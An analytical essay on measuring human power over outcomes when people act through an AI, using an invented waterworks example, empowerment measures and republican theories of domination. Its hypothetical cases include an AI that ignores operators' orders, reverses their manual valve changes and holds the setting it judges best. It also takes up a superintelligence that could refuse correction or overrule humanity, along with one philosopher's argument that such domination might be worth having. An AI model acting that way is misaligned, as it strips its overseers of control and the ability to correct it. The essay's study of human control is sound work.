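# Human power that depends on AI cooperation, and human control that does not

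## What it means to measure human power when an AI is involved

AI safety researchers use "human power" to mean the extent to which people's choices determine what happens in the world. Since 2005, researchers have proposed several formulas for estimating the power of a person, a group or a whole population, mostly from information theory and the mathematics of decision-making. These estimates are harder to interpret when people act through an AI system. What people can achieve then depends partly on how the system responds to their choices, so any estimate of their power requires an assumption about how the system behaves.

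An invented example shows the difficulty. A town's water system has eight settings, numbered 1 to 8, each a different arrangement of pumps, valves and reservoir levels. Every morning the operators order an AI to put the system in one of these settings, and by evening it has done so. The operators can also turn the valves by hand at the pumping station, but that way they can reach only settings 1 and 2.

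The operators' power over the water varies with the AI's behaviour, even though the operators, their skills and the town they serve stay the same. If the AI obeys, the operators can choose any of the eight settings. If someone has switched it off, they can choose only the two they can reach by hand. If it is running but refuses their orders, their power depends on whether it leaves the hand valves alone or moves them back, which the description so far does not specify.

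### Agents, states and policies

An agent is anything that chooses among actions. The water system has two agents, the AI and the operators. The operators count as one agent because they give one order a day. A state describes everything that affects what can happen next, such as the present setting, the condition of the pumps and whether the AI is running. An outcome is the later state, or the part of it that someone cares about, which for the operators is the setting in the evening.

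A policy is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. "Carry out whatever the operators order" is one policy the AI could have. "Carry out every order except 7 and 8" is another, and "hold setting 4 whatever they order" is a third. A policy also covers situations that never come up. If nobody orders setting 7 or 8 for a year, the first two policies produce the same behaviour that year, and the operators cannot tell from their logbook which of the two the AI has.

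### Empowerment, in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much control an agent has, meant to apply to any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person because having more of it gives each of them more options. Players of the board game Othello had made a similar discovery when they began to count "mobility", the number of moves open to them. But counting moves is too crude, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

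Klyubin and his co-authors therefore treated action as communication. The agent's action is the message it sends, the later state is the message that arrives, and the world in between is the channel. Mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory, measures how much the second reveals about the first. For an action A and a later state S it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The unit is the bit, and uncertainty among k equally likely possibilities is log2 k bits. Empowerment is the largest value that mutual information can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions:

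$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

Suppose the AI obeys. If the operators order setting 3 every day, the evening's setting is never uncertain, and the mutual information is zero. If they toss a coin to choose between 3 and 5, it is 1 bit. If they choose among all eight settings with equal probability, it is 3 bits, which is the maximum. Their empowerment is therefore 3 bits even if they always order setting 3, because the maximum depends on what they could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, that the calculation treats the agent as free to pick any action, whatever its habits.

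The arithmetic is this simple because every order has one certain result. H(S | A) is therefore zero, and the mutual information equals H(S), which is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment then reduces to log2 of the number of reachable outcomes. Eight settings give 3 bits, sixteen would give 4, and a single unavoidable outcome gives none. A second button for setting 5 would not increase empowerment. Salge and his co-authors illustrate this with a ten-by-ten maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. Five moves allow 3,125 sequences, but many end on the same square. Empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to about 11 reachable squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

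Empowerment falls when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the valves are worn, so that one order in ten ends at a wrong setting, with each of the seven wrong settings equally likely. The operators can still give eight different orders, but the evening's setting now depends less reliably on which one they gave, so their empowerment drops from 3 bits to about 2.25.

Any such number also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and his colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same for someone who looks only at the page, but different for someone who also feels the hand move. Their definition counts only differences that the agent can perceive. The water operators can tell all eight settings apart because they have a gauge, but a resident who cares only whether the taps run might regard the eight settings as two outcomes. The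 number also depends on the time allowed, or horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a small cell, with every wall one step away, has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. Their empowerment differs only over a longer horizon. Comparisons of people's power under different assumptions about an AI therefore need to use the same list of outcomes and the same horizon.

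Another objection is that channel capacity ignores what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise this objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and replace channel capacity with a measure based on the goals a person can attain. Like channel capacity, their measure gives log2 k bits to someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty.

### Why anyone measures it

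One reason to measure human power is to give an AI something to protect. A robot that can estimate how many outcomes remain open to the person beside it can avoid closing them off, without guessing which outcome that person prefers. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that a robot could use empowerment as a rule of thumb for protecting its human partner and responding to what the partner does. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, extend the idea to general-purpose AI and to whole populations. They argue in part that human preferences change and observers cannot reliably identify them, so an AI that aims at people's ability to pursue many goals has less to get wrong than one that aims at the goals it believes they have. They also warn that misaligned AI could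 disempower people suddenly or gradually.

The other reason is to find out whether people are losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the writing on that danger never says what control is, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes losing control of an AI from losing control of the things people care about. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. On this account, people can lose control in the broader sense through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control, and AI far short of superintelligence could cause this.

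Chin and her co-authors also discuss Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences in small steps. Because such a loss doesn't happen on a particular date, measuring human power at intervals might be the only way to notice it.

Empowerment covers half of what Chin and colleagues mean by control. It measures whether people can achieve a goal, but not whether the goal was their own. Operators who had come to want only what the AI suggested would still score 3 bits.

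Repeated measurements of power can also mislead. Suppose an inspector calculates the power of the water system's operators every year, each time assuming that the AI will carry out their orders. The result is 3 bits in both the first year and the twentieth, even if everyone who knew how to turn the valves by hand has retired by then.

### What the formula leaves open

Klyubin and his colleagues divide the world into the agent's actions, its sensors and a remainder, which they label R. Every other agent belongs to R, along with the pumps and the weather. R does not appear in the formula for empowerment, which needs only p(s | a), the probability of each later state given each action. But those probabilities already depend on what everyone else does. For the operators and their AI,

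$$p(s \mid a) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid a)\, p(s \mid a, b)$$

where a is what the operators do, b is what the AI does, and π is the AI's policy. The last factor is plumbing. It gives the setting that results from particular movements of the valves, and an engineer could work it out from the drawings. The drawings contain nothing about π. Until someone supplies it there is no channel between the operators and the water, and so no capacity to compute.

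Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the same point using an AI that can only talk. In the model, a person follows the AI's advice some fraction of the time and otherwise acts alone. If that fraction is above zero, the futures the person can bring about are undefined until someone specifies the AI's messages. Oberman therefore defines human power as what the person can guarantee whatever the AI says. The analysis also considers what the person could attain with no AI and what the person obtains given how the AI actually behaves.

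This problem predates its application to AI. Salge and his co-authors describe the empowerment of agents that share an environment as "intertwined", and in some environments one agent can gain only what another loses. Measuring empowerment in such a group requires a convention for handling the other agents' actions. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) have each agent treat the others' actions as noise on its own channel, and they hold those actions at zero when the agent picks its next move. This convention works for the simulated flock they study. At the waterworks, it would mean assuming that the AI moves no valves, which would leave the operators with only the two settings they can reach by hand.

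Averaging over everything the AI could do is also an assumption about the AI. Suppose the operators can order setting 3 or setting 4, and the AI delivers the one they order on half of all days and the other one on the rest. If the operators cannot tell which kind of day it is, either order leads to either setting with equal probability, and their empowerment over the two settings is zero. If they can tell, it is 1 bit, because on days when the AI does the opposite, they can order the setting they do not want. Salge and his colleagues observe more generally that a capacity computed from average behaviour can be zero even when the average of the capacities in each known state is not. By this measure, an AI that sometimes does the opposite of what it is told does not reduce the operators' empowerment as long as they can predict when it will do so. An assumption about an AI therefore has to cover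 both its policy and what people know of that policy.

Three assumptions about the AI matter most for human power. Under cooperation, the AI behaves as people expect, which in the water system means that it carries out the order. This is the usual case, and the one a supplier describes when it lists what customers can do with a product. Under noncooperation, the AI is still connected to the pumps but declines to carry out human choices or acts against them. Under removal, there is no AI, whether because the operators shut it down, the supplier withdrew it or it broke. Noncooperation and removal are easy to confuse because the morning's order goes unfulfilled in both, but under noncooperation the AI still controls the valves. Operators who switch off an AI that has stopped obeying do not get their eight settings back, because they could reach settings 3 to 8 only through the AI.

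## Whether options held by permission are power, and whether they are freedom

Political theorists have long argued about whether people have power, and whether they are free, if they get what they want only because someone stronger allows it. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument about freedom to AI. He concluded that even a kind superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would be humanity's master.

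### Power and luck

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry asked, in the title of an article, whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. His definitions, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote and discuss, start from what happens when a person does nothing. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability:

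$$\text{luck} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{not trying}) \qquad \text{decisiveness} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{trying}) - \text{luck}$$

Barry used "power" only for the range of opposition that a person can overcome. People have more power if their efforts would still make a difference when others were more hostile. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

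Suppose the AI at the waterworks ignores every order, moves the hand valves back whenever anyone touches them, and chooses the setting it calculates is best for the town. On 95 days in 100, this is the setting the operators would have ordered. Their luck is 0.95, but their decisiveness is zero and their empowerment is zero bits, because nothing they do affects the evening's setting. Now suppose a different AI obeys every order and picks a setting at random on days when nobody gives one. The operators' luck is one in eight, or 0.125, and their decisiveness is 0.875. The two AIs would look nearly alike in a survey of how often the operators got the setting they wanted, with 95 per cent for the AI that ignores them and 100 per cent for the AI that obeys.

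It is still unclear whether the obedient AI gives the operators power in Barry's sense. Decisiveness is assessed with everyone else's preferences as they are, and an AI disposed to obey is as favourable to the operators as any party could be. The operators' power depends on what they could achieve if the AI's preferences turned against them. Empowerment computed on the assumption that the AI obeys is therefore closer to Barry's decisiveness than to his power.

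Keith Dowding, a political scientist who took up Barry's distinction, addresses this question in his definition of power. Lukes and Haglund report that he defines power as the probability that a person who acts will succeed, calculated across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in other actors' preferences. On this definition, a change in other people's preferences can quickly alter someone's luck and decisiveness, but not their power.

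Dowding also noticed that luck need not be random. In *Rational Choice and Political Power* he argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky, because of systematic features of their society. His best-known example of this "systematic luck" is the owners of capital. Elected governments have their own reasons to keep the economy growing, so they often do what investors want before any investor asks. Investors may also have power, and Dowding's test is whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests. If they cannot, they were only lucky. In an interview with the journalist Zan Boag, he said that some people who are called powerful because they get so much have very few resources and are just lucky.

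People whose AI shares their aims could be in this position. Their good fortune would be predictable, because it would result from the AI's training, and it might last for generations. They would not learn whether they also had power until the AI's aims differed from their own.

### A reliable helper as a resource

Many people would reject this description. A carpenter's abilities include what she can do with a saw, and a general's include what his army can do. If a helper has carried out every order for twenty years, it seems unreasonable to leave the helper out when listing what its owner can do.

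There is much to be said for this view, because almost all political power depends on other people's cooperation. Lukes and Haglund give the example of a judge, whose power to sentence a defendant or declare a company bankrupt comes from rules that others accept. They also cite Václav Havel's essay about a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a slogan nobody reads in his shop window. The regime relied on millions of such small acts of compliance, and Havel urged his fellow citizens to stop performing them. If power that others could withdraw by refusing to cooperate did not count as power, neither the judge nor the regime would have had any.

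Dowding measures power by resources. Barry attacked this approach, and Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* that it produces fewer anomalies than Barry's definitions and gives empirical research a better foundation. On Dowding's account, people have power over others because of what they bring to a bargain with them. If such power "always depends upon a coalition of mutual or allied interests", as he writes, a cooperative AI might look like an ideal ally.

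But his definition gives two different answers for the waterworks, depending on whether the AI counts as equipment or as an actor. The definition holds everything fixed except the preferences of other actors. If the AI is equipment, like a pump, its obedience stays fixed, and the operators have power over all eight settings. If the AI is an actor, its preferences vary too, and in many of the resulting worlds the operators cannot get settings 3 to 8. The definition doesn't determine which classification is right.

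A better test is why the helper keeps helping. An employer can offer wages, enforce a contract and hire someone else, and these still work on an employee who would prefer other work. In his interview with Boag, Dowding describes someone who resists a bully so stubbornly that the bully gives up, and he counts the stubbornness as a sort of resource. A resource in this sense is something a person can use against an unwilling party. If the operators can retrain or replace the AI without its agreement, that ability is a resource, and it gives them the AI's services. If the AI obeys only because it is disposed to, the operators are lucky, and its record of obedience is evidence that their luck will probably continue.

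Lukes and Haglund object to the idea of systematic luck. When outcomes match someone's interests year after year, they argue, the match has causes, and people who call it luck stop looking for them. Capitalists do better in some countries than in others because of political choices, and the Scandinavian countries chose differently. The causes are easier to trace in the case of AI. If an AI shares people's aims, that is probably because a developer trained it to, so the match reflects the developer's power at the time. This is a fair criticism of luck as an explanation, but it does not show what the operators can do now. The developer may have lost the means to retrain the AI, and the operators may never have had them. We still need Dowding's test to find out what would happen if the AI's aims changed.

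Lukes and Haglund also argue that a party can have power without doing anything. A strong party can often do nothing without suffering for it, and they cite the United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. So people who no longer give orders because an AI anticipates what they want have not necessarily lost power. They may still be able to overrule the AI but have found no reason to.

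### Domination and the kindly master

Suppose the operators do have power over the water, but only as long as the AI allows it. Republican political theory, a tradition that goes back to Rome, holds that they are not free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans called the relation of master to slave *dominatio*, and contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the free person, whose choices did not depend on anyone else's wishes.

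Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to revive this idea. In his 1997 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "Interfere" covers removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, for a power that nobody checks, so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder never makes an unfair decision.

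The standard example is a slave with a benevolent master. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes a master who lets her slave do as he wants, though he does so only with her permission. Nobody interferes with him, so he would be free if freedom were just the absence of interference. Republican theorists think he is obviously not free. In Pettit's modern version, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets him say what he likes at election time. Pettit writes that the employer's will is still "ultimately in charge".

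Someone can also interfere without dominating. Simpson describes a man who wants to drink less and gives the key to his drinks cabinet to a friend, who agrees to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. If she refused because he annoyed her, or because she thought it was for his own good, she would be dominating him. An AI at the waterworks that delayed every order for setting 8 by a day would not dominate the operators if they had asked for the delay and could cancel it.

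According to Simpson, Pettit is concerned with who controls the power. Only an external check that removes the option of interfering, replaces it, or puts it out of the powerful party's mind is enough. Kindness is insufficient, and so is a sincere belief that interference would be wrong, because the powerful party might give up the belief or fail to act on it.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit focuses mainly on the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs, and he asks for adequate rather than perfect security in them. His rule of thumb, the "eyeball test", is that people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Trivial penalties need not count, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich and strong.

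### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow called his article *Friendly AI will still be our master*. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked in 1970 that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets, and some researchers have since treated a friendly superintelligence as the best available outcome. Sparrow thinks it would be a disaster. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates his case in numbered premises before replying to it. In a slightly different arrangement, it runs as follows:

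1. To be free is to live without domination, so people are unfree wherever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligent AI would have the capacity to interfere in human choices, and people could not control how it used that capacity.
3. Making the AI friendly would remove its wish to interfere and leave the capacity untouched.
4. People living with a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree.

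Since people should want to be free, Sparrow adds, they should not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow considers whether people could still be free if the AI interfered only for their good. He objects that such an AI would be a benevolent dictator, which would still decide what happens. He thinks better of an AI that consults people and then carries out what they decide, because a government that listens to reasons is better than one that doesn't. But citizens are free under such a government partly because they could overthrow it if it stopped listening, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

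The most demanding case is an AI that is guaranteed never to turn against people because it will never want to. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he maintains that people are still subject to the AI's will if it could destroy them should it want to. An AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to, would preserve their freedom. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, or that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent or as intelligent.

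### Whether only the probability matters

Other philosophers reject the first premise. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of freedom as non-interference against the republicans. They hold that an unused capacity to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On this view, a master who would certainly never interfere, whatever the slave did, does not make the slave less free.

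This view can explain more of the slave's predicament than it first seems to. Suppose he may go to town as long as he is polite to his master. He can go to town or be rude, but he cannot do both. Carter and Kramer count the combinations of actions open to a person, so the slave has lost something even on days when nobody interferes with him. They can therefore answer Pettit's objection that nobody becomes free by flattering the powerful. Flattery makes interference less likely, but someone who has to flatter has already lost every combination of actions that leaves the flattery out.

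The remaining dispute is whether a master who really would never interfere still dominates. Republicans say he does, and Carter and Kramer disagree. This is the whole disagreement about Sparrow's guaranteed AI, and I can find no experiment that would settle it, because both sides agree about everything that will happen.

The two sides disagree less about any AI that people might actually build, because its probability of interfering would not be zero. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of turning against people each year, independent of earlier years. Over fifty years, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Anyone who measures freedom by the probability of interference would count that as a serious loss, even though such events would be a hundred years apart on average.

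The probability would also be hard to estimate, because it is the chance that the AI would interfere if people did something it was disposed to prevent. A year in which nobody tried provides little evidence about that, just as nobody could tell from the waterworks logbook whether the AI would carry out an order for setting 7. Someone who accepts Carter and Kramer's account still needs to know what the AI would do in situations that have not come up.

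### Fellow citizens as a coalition

Simpson attacks the first premise from the opposite direction. He grants that a capacity to interfere is enough for domination and argues that, in that case, nobody has ever been free.

Simpson asks us to imagine three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can do so together. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent, the slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could join the attacker and overpower him. If all three are benevolent, the slave is safer, but still only their goodwill protects him, and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson sees no reason why goodwill should make the slave free when he has three masters if it did not when he had one.

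His second example is less artificial. A young Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager now sincerely believes in the equal dignity of all, and he draws his water without a thought of danger. Only their convictions prevent the other villagers from joining together to attack him. By the republican standard they therefore dominate him, and everyone else who lives among other people is dominated too, including presidents and generals.

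The police cannot solve the problem, because the state consists of people too. Pettit relies on citizens to keep the state in check by being ready to vote, protest and, as a last resort, revolt. But Simpson argues that if a scattered population has that much power over a government, it has at least as much over any one citizen.

One reply is that domination always holds between a single agent and its victim. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who does not endorse this view, has proposed a test for it, which is whether one party's decision to interfere would result in interference if everyone else's will stayed fixed. No single villager passes this test, because each would need helpers and the others would refuse. Simpson answers that Pettit cannot use the test, since it would also imply that the people have no power over the government. Pettit's 2026 paper offers another reply. Its modest standard,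 which appeals to norms and the fear of ostracism, drops the claim that any possible coalition makes people unfree and allows that security can be good enough without being complete.

Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, that is, on other people having decent characters. If he is right, we already rely on the good character of others. Relying on an AI's would still be different, because a coalition of neighbours has to form before it can do any harm. Someone must propose the attack, enough others must agree, and each person who refuses makes it harder. The superintelligence in Sparrow's argument would need nobody's agreement. It would pass Kolodny's test alone, so it counts as a master even under the most lenient version of the republican theory. Simpson has shown that freedom from domination cannot be all or nothing, and Pettit already allows that it comes in degrees.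 A sensible measure of those degrees is the number of independent minds that would have to change before someone could hurt you.

### Whether an AI can be a master

The second premise assumes that an AI can dominate. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram denied this in a 2022 essay that Hamilton discusses. They argued that algorithms have no wills, so being subject to one is not being subject to another's will. Handing decisions to an algorithm might even reduce domination, they said, because officials would have less discretion and the decisions would not depend on whether someone is hungry or in a bad mood. But they added that if a bank decides on loans by algorithm, customers must be able to challenge the results, or the algorithm will transmit its makers' will.

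Hamilton thinks the algorithms behind social media and online advertising already dominate their users. He gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that ring advertisements will appear on other devices in the house and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour to forestall something he cannot control, as a slave might with a master. Hamilton also cites an experiment in which Facebook showed some users more positive posts and others more negative ones, and found that their own posts shifted in the same direction. He acknowledges recent research that plays down the harm such algorithms do, but he thinks the companies' ability to influence people is enough for domination, whether or not they use it.

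His political examples are more serious. Facebook had to decide whether to leave up posts in which Myanmar's military incited hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Before an election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the government's demands to censor some content on X. The people affected had no way to hold either company to account.

Hamilton argues that users can't easily leave companies such as Google, because avoiding them would mean giving up most of the internet and often one's job. Even someone who leaves still lives under politicians whom other users elected. He wants people to have what Pettit called "antipower", some control over whoever has power over them. A button that lets users see less of something on a platform gives them a little antipower, and international institutions able to hold the companies to account would give them more.

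By Pettit's own standards, the case against the companies is stronger than the case against the algorithms. Pettit writes in 2026 that a dominating party must be aware of its power, because an agent that did not know it could interfere would in effect be unable to. A platform's executives know what they can do to its users, but an algorithm that ranks posts does not, in any ordinary sense. The man with the ring has a remedy that takes a few clicks, and Pettit does not ask that people be safe from trivial burdens. Hamilton's examples mostly concern domination by people who own AI, and republicans can oppose that domination with the laws and courts they have always recommended.

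Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Its constitution confines it to that task, and human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Even so, he finds that the arrangement fails the test of non-domination.

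Rost compares AI with existing institutions. Central banks make decisions that most citizens could not make for themselves, but legislators understand enough to judge the results, and they occasionally change a bank's mandate. A parliament, a court and the experts of its member states check the European Commission. When such a body has too much power, republicans recommend better oversight, a narrower mandate or different officials. Rost argues that when the power comes from the gap in ability itself, "this prescription loses its target". A right to override the AI means little if people lack the practical ability to use it. He concludes that the problem calls for new political theory, because better institutions could not solve it.

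Rost considers the objection that a test taken from republican theory was bound to produce this result, and answers that the same framework gives mixed results when applied to existing institutions. His argument is weaker in its step from ability to power. Pettit's definition concerns the capacity to interfere in particular choices, and being far more intelligent than its operators does not by itself let an AI move a valve. Rost and Sparrow both assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way around any barrier people put up. The second premise therefore depends on a prediction about machines that do not yet exist.

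### Whether domination could be worth having

Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He replaces the AI with God, who on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control it or look it in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right about AI, the same premises imply that people should not want God to exist. Many people, including some atheists, do want God to exist, so they have to reject one of the premises.

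Luck suggests rejecting the claim that people should want to be completely free. He describes a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation in the galaxy. The plan succeeds if humanity's superintelligence cannot act against human interests, but if it can do so when appropriate, it stops the plan. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while still open to interference by something that interferes only when it is right to.

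He draws a more familiar comparison from Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents unavoidably dominate their children. A society could prevent this only by giving up the intimacy and care that children need, so it should aim for the least domination compatible with raising them well.

Both comparisons show that freedom is not the only thing worth wanting, which Sparrow can accept, but neither does much to make rule by an AI attractive. Readers of the galaxy story know that the AI is right because Luck, who wrote it, says so. The people in the story know only that something they cannot control has overruled them, and a mistaken AI would look the same to them. Parents' rule ends when children grow up, and until then teachers, relatives and courts keep some watch on the parents. Luck himself mentions the differences between children and adults, and says he is not particularly confident that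 a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

His argument does count against Sparrow's demand for an AI that *cannot* act against human interests. If the galactic conquerors had such an AI, it could not stop them. Anyone who shares Luck's intuition about that case wants the AI to keep some power to refuse, and has to decide how much domination to accept in return.

### A master that someone designed

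Subjects did not choose the character of their slaveholder, king or employer, whereas an AI's dispositions come from its training. This difference changes the argument in several places, beginning with the third premise.

Republicans distrust a master's goodwill because the master can choose to withdraw it. Simpson notes that Pettit makes one exception: an inner restraint can count as a real check if it disables the powerful party, as a phobia does. Someone with a paralysing fear of water is no threat to swimmers, even if she wants to drown them. If training could give an AI a restraint that it could not overcome or argue itself out of, then friendliness would remove the capacity to interfere as well as the wish, and the third premise would be false. Sparrow's worry that such an AI would no longer be an agent seems overstated. As Luck observes, most people cannot form a genuine desire to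 torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts their agency because of it.

A "friendly" AI could therefore be one that could choose to interfere but never does, or one that cannot choose to interfere. Only the second would satisfy a republican. The two might behave identically for as long as anyone watched, so telling them apart would require knowledge of how the AI works.

If a company can retrain an AI whenever it likes, the people who depend on that AI also depend on the company, and a restraint that the company can lift does not protect them from the company. The friend with the key to the drinks cabinet was not his master, because the man who wanted to drink less had set the terms and could change them. By the same reasoning, an AI's restraints make people free only if those people, or institutions answerable to them, set the restraints and can revise them.

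The difficulty returns when people try to revise an AI. Suppose an AI is corrigible, meaning it is disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. They can then redesign it whenever they disapprove of what it does, which looks like the external control that Pettit asks for. But if the AI could refuse to be redesigned and never does, they control it only by its permission. Rost describes the problem as an AI accepting constraints that it could overcome. Corrigibility makes people free, in the republican sense, only if the AI cannot abandon it or if they can correct the AI without its help.

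Making the restraints permanent would avoid this, but Sparrow notes that an AI with fixed motives would keep acting on its designers' idea of human interests even if people came to see their interests differently. People would then be subject to an irreversible decision, made before many of them were born, rather than to the AI's changing will.

Rost also mentions the possibility of building several superintelligent systems with different aims and having them check one another. The systems would then resemble Simpson's three masters. If no system could overpower people without help from another, none would pass Kolodny's test alone, and people would be better placed than under a single system. How much better depends on whether the systems could go wrong together. Three human masters have separate upbringings and reasons for being kind, but three AIs trained by similar methods on similar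 data might share a flaw that turned them all against people at once, which would mean that people had been depending on a single will.

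## Human power computed under cooperation, noncooperation and removal

The water operators' power depends on the policy the AI follows. Conditional, guaranteed and fallback power are the operators' power under three different assumptions about the AI. These names are not standard. Researchers in AI safety, game theory, control engineering and information theory have made these assumptions separately, usually under other names.

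### One formula with different assumptions

Let C(π) be the operators' empowerment when the AI follows policy π. Conditional power is C(π̂), where π̂ is the policy people expect. Guaranteed power is the lowest value of C(π) over all policies in a stated set Π. To find fallback power, an engineer deletes the AI from the model, describes the equipment that would remain, and computes the capacity C₀ of the resulting channel.

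$$E_{\text{cond}} = C(\hat{\pi}) \qquad E_{\text{guar}} = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi) \qquad E_{\text{fall}} = C_0$$

Subtraction then gives two gaps:

$$\text{discretionary power} = E_{\text{cond}} - E_{\text{guar}} \qquad \text{dependence gap} = E_{\text{cond}} - E_{\text{fall}}$$

Discretionary power is the part of human power that people hold only while the AI chooses to cooperate. The dependence gap is the part they would lose if the AI were removed.

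As long as Π includes the expected policy, guaranteed power cannot exceed conditional power, so discretionary power is never negative. The dependence gap, however, can be negative. If people expect the AI to ignore every order, move the hand valves back and choose the setting it thinks best for the town, the operators' conditional power is 0 bits. Without the AI they would have 1 bit, so the dependence gap is −1 bit, and switching the AI off would increase their power.

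Most of these quantities have published equivalents. Heitzig and Potham compute a form of conditional power, because they include the robot's policy when they estimate how likely a person is to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a person has power y while the robot is active and less power, x, while it is inactive, so y − x is a dependence gap. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) describes what a group of players can bring about if everyone outside the group keeps acting as before, which is conditional power for a group. It also notes that other assumptions about how outsiders respond would give the group different options.

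*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses coalition logic, a formal language in which a group can enforce an outcome only if it has a joint plan that works whatever everyone else does. Guaranteed power applies the same requirement to a whole range of outcomes. Oberman's model of an AI that gives advice covers all three cases and is the closest match to all three definitions.

### The waterworks in numbers

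One more detail of the waterworks now needs fixing: the system returns to setting 1 if neither the operators nor the AI set it.

If people expect the AI to obey, conditional power is 3 bits. If the AI is removed, the operators can reach only two settings by hand, so fallback power is 1 bit and the dependence gap is 2 bits.

Guaranteed power depends on which valves the AI's motors can turn. Suppose they can turn all of them, including the hand valves, and let Π contain every policy the AI could carry out with its motors. One policy in Π is to hold setting 4 whatever anyone does, which leaves the operators with 0 bits of power because all their actions lead to the same setting. Power can't be lower than 0 bits, so this is their guaranteed power, and all 3 bits of their conditional power are discretionary.

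The town now fits a lock that disconnects the AI's motors from the whole system until evening as soon as someone takes hold of the hand valves. The AI can still ignore every order, but it can no longer undo what the operators do by hand. They can always choose between settings 1 and 2, so they have at least 1 bit. If the AI held setting 4, they could also get that setting by leaving the valves alone, and three possible outcomes would give them 1.58 bits. The least favourable AI holds setting 1 or 2, which adds nothing to what they can do by hand, so their guaranteed power is exactly 1 bit. Their discretionary power falls from 3 bits to 2.

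Changing the hand valves and the lock produces other combinations, all in bits:

| Arrangement | Conditional | Guaranteed | Fallback | Discretionary | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand valves for two settings, no lock | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hand valves for two settings, lock | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand valves for all eight settings, no lock | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hand valves for all eight settings, lock | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
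| No hand valves | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Conditional power is 3 bits in every arrangement, so measuring it alone would not distinguish them. The two gaps also vary independently. Operators with hand valves for all eight settings but no lock would lose no power if the AI were removed, yet they can do nothing against it while it runs. Better hand valves raise fallback power, but they raise guaranteed power only if there is also a lock.

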